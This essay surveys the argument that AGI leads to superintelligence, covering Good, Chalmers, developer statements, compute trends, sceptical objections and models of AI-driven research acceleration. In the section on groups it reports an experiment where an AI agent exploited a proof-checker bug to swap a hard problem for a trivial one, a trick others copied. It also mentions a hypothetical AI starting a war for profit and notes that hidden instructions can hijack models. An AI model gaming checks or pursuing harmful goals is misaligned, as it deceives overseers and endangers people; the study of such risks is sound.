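# The argument that AGI leads to superintelligence, and how misalignment and misuse risks grow with capability

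## The argument and its steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies that develop AI expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. They also warn that more capable systems could do more harm, either because a system acts in ways its developers did not intend or because someone uses it to hurt people. OpenAI made both claims in its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

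The two claims usually appear together, but either could be true without the other. The harm AI can do might grow with each advance even if AI stops improving at about human level. Or AI might go far past human level while its developers keep the risk down.

### What the terms mean

Developers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. OpenAI's 2023 statement used the term for AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a lower threshold, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first such system will exceed people at many tasks from the start, since current models already do and fall short mainly in generality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft set two conditions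 for AGI: the system must do better than people at most economically valuable work, and it must earn a profit of $100 billion or more.

How much of the argument remains to be made depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means "generally smarter than humans", then granting that AGI will arrive means granting that AI will pass human level, and only the distance from there to superintelligence is in dispute. If AGI means matching the median human, the claim that AI will pass human level needs separate support. This lower bar also complicates the idea that AGI would take over AI research. The median human cannot do AI research, so a system that merely matched that person at everything could not do it either. The first AGI would have to be far better than the median human at programming and designing experiments, which the uneven profile that Genewein and colleagues expect would allow. The profit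 test depends on sales as well as ability, so a system capable of research could fail it if the company that owned the system chose not to sell it.

The threshold for superintelligence also varies. Genewein and colleagues set it above large groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to 2010 because experts who could use any tool could build an ASI and have it do the work, so no machine could ever count as better than people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each exceeds humans in only one domain. A system at expert level in every field but above it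 in none would fall between AGI and ASI. Because this threshold is so high, a reader can doubt that superintelligence is coming and still expect machines that outdo any individual person.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues or does something its developers or users did not intend, with no human directing it to cause harm. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defines both terms more broadly. It counts as misuse every application that violates laws and democratic values, including censorship and surveillance as well as scams and phishing. It counts as misalignment any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. A system that faithfully helps a criminal could therefore count as both. The narrower definitions avoid this overlap because they depend on whether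 a person intends the harm. Under them, preventing misalignment would not remove the danger of misuse, because a system that does exactly what its user intends is as useful to a malicious user as to anyone else. OpenAI also lists societal disruption, such as rising inequality, as a category of failure, but this lies outside the argument about misalignment and misuse.

### Good's passage and Chalmers's reconstruction

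The best-known early form of the argument appears in the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord spells out a step that Good left implicit, which is that the process can repeat. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the last.

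This process, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help build still better ones, is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the much stronger case in which the process compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Ord both end their quotations before it, while the neuroscientist Christof Koch includes it in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of a book on superintelligence. The argument therefore included the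 problem of control from the beginning, but Good still supported building such a machine. He opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He thought the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

Good's reasoning starts from a machine that is already far above any human. It does not explain how AI would reach human level, or how it would get from human level to the point where the explosion begins. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, supplied those steps. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.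 His argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time limits are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be close to trivial.

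Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise, which he calls the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will in time be able to emulate it. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same faster. The second premise, the extension premise, depends on how people create the first human-level AI. If they use an "extendible" method, they can improve the method and get a more intelligent system. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

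The third premise, amplification, is a stricter form of Good's argument. One step is the difference in intelligence between the first AI that is more intelligent than its creator and that creator. If that AI can create a successor at least one step more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, then enough steps add up to superintelligence. This depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to resist.

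The argument so far assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing, which many researchers dispute. Chalmers therefore gives a second version that avoids the word "intelligence". It needs only some capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can build programs that are better still at programming. Other capacities, such as doing science or creating weapons, would then rise too, but only as far as they correlate with the first. A rapid rise in programming ability does not by itself establish a rapid rise in the ability to make weapons or deceive people, so anyone claiming such a danger has to show the connection in each case.

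### The developers' version

Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will exist, and treats whether its arrival would be good or bad as a separate question. OpenAI's 2023 statement addresses both. OpenAI wrote that the first AGI "will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It expected that progress would probably continue from there, possibly at the rate of the past decade for a long time, but allowed that progress "could hit a wall". It treated AI that speeds up its own development as a special case, in which major changes could come surprisingly quickly, especially in the final stages. It warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could too.

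Good and Chalmers argue that AI would reach superintelligence through machines that design better machines, whereas OpenAI argues that ordinary progress could be enough and that this feedback loop would make it happen sooner.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had once seen the arrival of AGI as a discontinuous moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This changed its view of the path to superintelligence only a little, since its 2023 statement had already placed AGI on a continuum and preferred a gradual transition. OpenAI contrasted its new view with its approach in 2019, when it held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. If progress comes in jumps, developers must practice for AGI by treating present systems with more caution than their power warrants.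 Continuous progress would let them release each system, watch what goes wrong and apply the lesson to the next. According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejected this history, pointing out that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual approach. The Decoder also remarks that the revised view suits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

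OpenAI's 2025 statement retained the claim about risk, saying of misalignment, "The more power the AI has, the bigger potential consequences are." The claim is no weaker if progress is continuous, but developers then have no obvious moment to switch from ordinary to exceptional precautions.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Its reason for the limits was that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In a post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

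Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the subject mainly as a forecasting problem. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least where many AI systems work together, and they name four routes beyond it: greater scale, new methods, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement. They also think current methods may just as well reach their limits by the end of the decade.

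Microsoft's Superintelligence team, led by Ali Farhadi, is building the company's own frontier models, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, calls the aim "Humanist Superintelligence", a system that serves people and stays under their control. He warns of an autonomous "silicon species" that sets its own goals and competes with humans for resources, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of 'Rights'*. He has ruled out "superintelligence at any cost" (Tom's Guide, *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likewise said that any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity and remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*).

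Suleyman aimed part of his criticism at Anthropic because it trains its Claude models on a document that leaves open whether Claude has interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his own warning about AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, shortly before. Tom's Guide describes the two men as disagreeing about how to train a model, but both alarmed about where AI could lead. All of these companies have products to sell, so their statements are better evidence of what they intend and expect than of what will happen.

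### The premises

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. AI can reach human level.
2. Nothing stops AI progress at human level.
3. AI research done by AI may speed up the step from human level to superintelligence.
4. Greater capability makes misalignment and misuse more harmful.
5. Prevention may not keep pace with capability.

The first two premises lead to superintelligence at some date, and the third concerns how soon. The last two lead to the conclusion that risk grows with capability. Chalmers wrote that superintelligence *will* come unless defeaters prevent it. Much of the wording here is deliberately more modest, and the premises mostly concern what can or may happen. A critic therefore can't refute them by showing only that things might go otherwise. For the same reason, they do not establish that a catastrophe is likely.

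The blog essay *the singularity overview and framework* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) also divided the argument into parts, separating an Explosion thesis from an Unfriendliness thesis and an Inevitability thesis. It cautioned that such divisions can hide important connections. Dividing the argument is reasonable here because most of the premises are independent, but the caution also applies because one of them is not.

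Human level might turn out to be a ceiling for AI, and even if it isn't, nobody may ever build AI that goes beyond it. Whether AI would speed up its own progress by doing AI research is a separate question. AI could reach superintelligence more slowly without that speed-up, as OpenAI's 2023 statement allows, and even with the speed-up it could hit a limit first. The feedback loop could also start before AGI. Chalmers notes that a system well below human level could in principle start it, if that system were good enough at improving itself or designing successors.

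The claim that capability makes failures more harmful does not depend on any of this. It applies to every increase in capability, including those below human level. In Scientific American, Koch gives the example of a narrow AI whose only aim is to maximise investment returns, which could start a war to profit from hedges it had placed on the affected industries. The claim also covers both misalignment and misuse, and one could be solved without the other. Developers might learn to make systems that never depart from their instructions, which would deal with misalignment but leave the risk of misuse unchanged.

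Only the premise about prevention draws support from another, because its strength depends partly on how fast AI improves. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between successive models would also deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. But prevention could fall behind even without recursive self-improvement, for instance because cautious companies lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

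## How AI could pass human level

The second premise is that nothing stops AI progress at human level. Human intelligence evolved under constraints that do not apply to computers. A brain has to fit inside a skull, runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, and must learn everything it knows within one lifetime. AI systems have their own limits, such as the cost of chips and electricity, but there is no obvious reason why those limits should take effect at human level. Genewein and colleagues turn this point into a forecast by asking what advantages digital systems have over brains, how fast those advantages grow, and what might hinder progress.

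### What digital systems gain from more computing power

An AI system is a program, and its developers have the complete code. They can run it on any computer that is powerful enough, move it to a better one later, and copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Training another surgeon takes years, but a company with one capable AI system can start a thousand more as soon as it has the hardware, and pause them when the work is done.

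Copies can share experience as well. One copy can record what it saw and did, and the others can learn from the recording. Identical copies can also pool the changes that learning makes to their parameters. People have to put what they have learned into words, which loses much of it, and other people then have to take the time to read it. Digital systems also take in information far faster than people (a language model can process several books in seconds) and hold much more of it in memory.

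All of these advantages grow with computing power, since more hardware allows faster processing, larger memories and more copies. People benefit from better computers too, but their reading speed and working memory stay the same. The gap therefore widens with each improvement in hardware, even if nobody improves the design of the AI.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate how much faster than a person an AI could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If a computer needed a thousand switches to imitate one firing of a neuron, they estimate that an AI would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation is very rough, and the thousand is an assumption,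 not a prediction. Present systems perform many billions of operations to produce one word, so the speed of a transistor is a poor guide to the speed of a whole system.

Digital systems have disadvantages too. Analogue hardware such as the brain could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks slow communication has made people more intelligent by forcing them to compress what they know into abstractions and build rich mental models of one another. A machine that can transmit everything might never need to do either. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human abstractions to some degree, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

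### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

AI systems could be faster or more numerous than people without being any smarter. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example was an emulated brain running at 10,000 times biological speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

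The first two forms require only human-level AI and a lot of hardware. But speed helps little when work must wait for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial, and numbers help most when a problem divides into parts. Quality superintelligence is harder to argue for because nobody has an example of it above human level. But AI could meet the threshold set by Genewein and colleagues, outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts, without it. Someone who doubts that machines will ever have thoughts beyond human reach could therefore still expect superintelligence in this sense. Bostrom also argued that each form could in time create the other two, so which arrives first may matter less than whether any of them arrives.

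### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new algorithm does the same job with half the computation, the effect is the same as doubling the hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times a year. Because each gain applies on top of the others, the three multiply:

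1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 as a conservative estimate. Small differences in the yearly rate become very large when they compound:

| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends, rounded down | 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| All three trends, unrounded | 11.25 | about 180,000 | about 32 billion |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year instead of 3 | 22.5 | about 5.8 million | about 33 trillion |
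| Investment stops growing, rounded down | 4 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |

The third row uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues also cite. After ten years of growth at the rounded rate, developers could run more copies of a present-day system for each one running now than there are people alive. This assumes they use the whole gain to run copies, but they would probably use much of it for larger models and research.

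Investment growth is the trend least likely to last. Growth of 2.5 times a year for ten years would multiply spending by about 9,500. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so spending in the final year would far exceed today's world economic output. The last row of the table is therefore the most useful for a sceptic. Even on that assumption, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Genewein and colleagues call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work that AI can do now would become a cheap commodity even if the best systems never improved.

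A ten-billionfold increase in effective compute could increase ability by much less than ten-billionfold. Performance often follows a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power reduces a model's error by the same proportion. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the error of models predicting text fell with roughly the twentieth root of computing power. At that rate, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and ten billion times by about two thirds. If useful ability tracked this error closely, exponential growth in effective compute would bring only slow progress.

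The two may not track each other closely, however. A slightly better text predictor might solve a kind of problem that its predecessor always failed. Genewein and colleagues think anything between linear and exponential growth in capability is possible, and they cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that performance on many benchmarks had accelerated in recent years. Benchmarks can also give a false impression of slowing progress. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that returns are diminishing, on the grounds that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, whether or not AI progress is slowing.

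### Scaling, new methods and groups

Scaling is the route with the most evidence behind it. Developers train larger models on more data and let them use more computation on each answer, for instance by working through a problem at length before replying. Performance has improved fairly predictably with scale. If that trend continued past human level, a system could become superintelligent without any fundamentally new idea.

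Raw computation alone achieves very little, even if intelligence is a kind of search through possible explanations or plans. A chess program that tried every sequence of moves would run out of computing power long before it played well. Strong programs rely on built-in assumptions about which moves to ignore. These assumptions make the search feasible, but if they are wrong, they can rule out the best answer, and more hardware will not correct them. Giving present models longer to think also brings diminishing returns. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that scaling individual systems will eventually have to be combined with new methods.

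Developers currently train a large neural network on human-made data, refine it with feedback and practice tasks, and then freeze it. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this method is insufficient even for AGI. A frozen model does not keep learning from its work as an employee does. Models also struggle with very long tasks and with planning reliably when circumstances change. Many researchers are trying to add these abilities to existing systems, and Genewein and colleagues see such additions as an evolution of the current approach. A paradigm shift would replace more of it, perhaps with a different kind of network or with chips that work more like neurons.

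Nobody can forecast a paradigm shift, so this route is weak as a prediction. It works better as a reply to the claim that progress will end when present methods reach their limits, since researchers would then have a strong reason to look for others. But anyone can answer any obstacle by appealing to an idea no one has had yet, so this reply can't by itself show that superintelligence will arrive soon.

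The third route is for many AGI systems to work together. Even if progress on individual systems stopped at human level, developers could run them in very large numbers as effective compute kept growing. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the AI population could grow about 25 times a year. At that rate, a thousand systems would become 390 million in four years. The systems could divide a problem into parts, specialise, and combine their results, as people do in companies and research fields. They might coordinate through a market or under central direction. An AI chief executive could talk to all 50,000 employees of a company, whereas a human one has to rely on layers of managers.

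Whether such a group would be much smarter than its members depends on the task, because some problems are hard to divide. Human groups also benefit from differences between people, whereas a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Close communication can also spread errors. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents worked on mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The same group both spread the trick and resisted it, so adding more agents does not reliably produce better work.

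These routes can reinforce one another. A better method makes each AI in a group more capable, and cheaper computation allows the group to be larger. The fourth route, recursive improvement, could accelerate all of them.

### Obstacles

Genewein and colleagues pair each obstacle they identify with something that might overcome it, and they leave open which side will win.

The most familiar problem is a shortage of training data. The supply of text grows more slowly than the models, and by one estimate high-quality text will run out this decade. Models can write more, but performance levels off or gets worse when developers repeatedly train models on unselected output from earlier models. The solution is to train on selected output instead. A system can use extra computation to find a better answer than it would normally give, and developers can train the next system on that answer. AlphaZero,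 Google DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in roughly this way, by playing against itself. Simulations can also supply data. These methods work best where a computer can check the result, as in games, programming and formal mathematics. It is much less clear how a system would generate reliable training data about diplomacy or medicine.

Cost and energy are more likely to slow scaling than to block every route past human level. Enough revenue from AI could pay for more chips and power stations, and more efficient algorithms reduce the need for both. But chips spend a growing share of their time moving data to and from memory and between one another, so doubling the number of chips may not double the useful work. These limits matter more for pure scaling, which needs ever larger budgets, than for better algorithms, which could raise capability on existing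 hardware.

Neural networks may also turn out to be the wrong foundation. Current models state falsehoods confidently, and hidden instructions in a document can hijack them. They can also learn the wrong lesson from watching others act, because a record of someone's actions does not show the reasons for them. Genewein and colleagues note that successive models have improved on all of these problems, but do not rule out that some will need a different approach, especially if the cause is training on data collected in advance.

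A more fundamental obstacle is the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, suggests that AI trained on human work may be confined to human concepts. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but written with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. People developed such concepts over centuries by observing the world and testing their ideas against it. If AI has to do the same, the speed of experiments would limit its progress, since faster chips would not, for example, make cells grow faster. The proposed solution is to train AI through direct interaction with the world. Even if that failed, large groups of human-level systems could still use existing human concepts to outperform human organisations. In Bostrom's terms,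 the barrier is mainly an obstacle to quality superintelligence, and speed and collective superintelligence remain possible.

The other obstacles the report lists are that research gets harder as a field matures, that nobody knows how to evaluate superhuman work well, and that governments or the public may deliberately slow development.

### The theoretical limit

Genewein and colleagues support the idea that intelligence continues past human level with a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score. It rates an agent by its average performance across all the environments a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones:

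Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical construction by Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world and assigns higher probability to simpler ones. It updates those probabilities as it observes what happens, and always takes the action with the highest expected long-term reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including ones that never finish. But programs can approximate it, and the approximations improve with more computation.

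The scale, which averages an agent's performance across all computable environments, has no break at human level. This gives only limited support to the claim that AI could pass that level. Most computable environments don't matter to anyone, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean better medicine or engineering. The theory also gives no practical estimate of how much computation further progress would take. Simple approximations of AIXI need so much extra computation for each gain that nobody could use them to build a superintelligence.

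Even a superintelligence would have limits. It could not send information faster than light or compute without energy. It would have to wait for experiments that it could not simulate accurately, and building things would take time and materials. Some mathematical questions have no answer that any program can find. These limits rule out omnipotence, but we can infer little from them about what a superintelligence could do. Chess programs beat the best human players even though no computer will ever search every possible game. Whether a superintelligence could cure ageing likewise depends on whether good approximate solutions exist, and Genewein and colleagues think there may be no way to know without looking for them.

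### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the view of AI as an impending superintelligence. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors in it. They do not predict that AI capabilities will stop improving. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

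One reason to doubt the concept is that intelligence may not be a single scale on which AI can pass people. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a similar case for a nonlinear view, on which a system could make strange errors on easy tasks and still have general intelligence, or score brilliantly on an IQ test and still lack broad ability. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not one quantity, but they maintain in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another supplement to their book, that there are levels AI has not reached. Genewein and colleagues also expect uneven progress.

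The claim that AI can pass human level survives this objection because it does not depend on a single scale. A system could outperform people at chemistry, then law, then programming, and eventually nearly everything. But the objection does mean that success on some difficult tests doesn't prove that the rest will follow.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that human ability is not fixed by biology. People became capable by mastering tools, and AI is one of those tools, so the right comparison is between AI alone and trained people using AI. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where AI far outperforms such people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. Forecasting, they argue, leaves less room than chess for computation to give a large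 advantage. Much of what decides an election, for example, is unpredictable, and a good team with simple tools may already be near the limit of accuracy.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have brought people to the best possible performance in a forecasting contest. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this misses their point, since they never based human ability on evolution. The disagreement is about whether a person using an AI can do better than the AI alone. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the point at which an AI performs as well alone as with help from a large group of people. They instead chose to compare AI with experts limited to the technology of 2010. An AI could therefore pass their threshold even if people using AI still performed better, and both sides would be right by their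 own standards.

Their other main distinction is between capability and power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they argue that the word "intelligence" blurs the two, and that separating them undermines the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. An extremely capable system may still have little control over events, because people decide what it can access and what it may do. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reaches a similar view with a different argument. He points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A reader of the essay replied that intelligence can be an important source of power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and that AI systems could gain power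 as groups.

The distinction is sound, but it gives no reason for capability to stop at human level. It bears on a later step of the argument, because a system that passed that level might not automatically be able to cause great harm. The harm would also depend on what people had connected the system to.

Results from 2026 give more reason to doubt the claim that AI will far outperform people at only a few real-world tasks. The revised version of *From AGI to ASI* cites AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It also cites a system that found and checked nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Both are real work that goes well beyond games. But as in chess, a machine can test many of the answers, which lets AI make use of enormous amounts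 of computation. These results do not test the predictions about elections or persuasion. A fair test of the persuasion prediction would have to measure whether people acted against their own interests, which is harder to bring about than a change of opinion.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their view is about how slowly technology changes society. This protects it from evidence about capabilities, but it also cannot show that capabilities will stay near human level. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

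### LeCun's objection

Most developers use large language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that these models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however large they become, because text describes only a small part of what people know about the world. By the age of four, a child has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text, and has learned from it how objects move and what happens when someone pushes them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed systems that learn a model of the world from observation and use it to plan.

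He has also argued that errors accumulate. A language model writes one piece of a word at a time, and each piece might take the answer off course. If each step has a chance e of error and the system can never recover, an answer of n steps has a (1 − e)^n chance of being correct. With an error rate of 1%, a 500-step answer would be right less than 1% of the time.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions no longer describe how these systems work. The systems can notice a mistake and go back to fix it, and they can run a program or a proof checker to find mistakes they missed. Genewein and colleagues cite another 2026 result, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Work of that length takes millions of steps, so if errors could not be corrected, an error rate of just one in 100,000 steps would have made success practically impossible.

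LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to answer with results like these, because mathematics and programming already exist as symbols. A system can prove theorems without knowing how to load a dishwasher. The results also don't show that language models alone are enough, since the systems behind them rely on extensive practice with feedback, outside tools and software that organises their work. Genewein and colleagues agree with LeCun that enlarging a text predictor alone will not produce AGI. They disagree with him mainly because they think developers may be able to add what is missing to existing systems. LeCun still expects machines to surpass people eventually, but by another route. If he is right about language models, superintelligence would probably take longer to arrive, and the large sums that companies are spending on today's approach would do less to bring it closer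 than they hope.

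## How AI research done by AI could speed up the step

The third premise is that AI research done by AI may speed up the step from human level to superintelligence. Each improved system could do more research than the last, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Each round of improvement could therefore take less or more time than the one before. Economists and AI researchers have built models to work out which effect would be stronger.

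### The loop

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do all the work of its human researchers. It runs them on a fixed set of chips, and they find a way to run an equally capable model with half the computing power. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. If the process keeps accelerating without new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated such a loop with a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

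Feedback of this sort is not new. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips already power better tools for designing chips. But human engineers do much of the design work, and their number does not double with each new chip.

AI could also improve itself through hardware, and the feedback loops for different kinds of improvement run at very different speeds. Ord thinks it could take decades to design a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, and months to improve pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. Rewriting the software that connects a model to its tools could take seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the rest of the system improves too.

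Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several such feedback loops at once and find that loops too weak to sustain an acceleration individually can sustain one together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop, which is why most of the debate concerns software.

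### The growth model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Ord shows how it applies to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. L is the amount of research labour, and Ȧ is the rate at which A increases:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

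The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, then with the same number of researchers, each doubling of A reduces its percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

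With a constant number of human researchers, growth slows down. But if AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how efficient the AI is. Labour then equals computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

Substituting this into the first equation gives:

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, the shape of the growth depends only on the exponent of A, which is p = 1 + λ − β. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as AI improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When p is below 1, AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" for the outcome when p is above 1 and "fizzle" for the outcome when p is below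 1.

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the exponent, here called p. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses it for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles, which is λ/β in the equation above. Both quantities have a threshold at 1, which they exceed exactly when λ is greater than β. Away from the threshold they differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then p is 1.2 and r is 1.5. From here on, p always means the exponent and r means λ/β.

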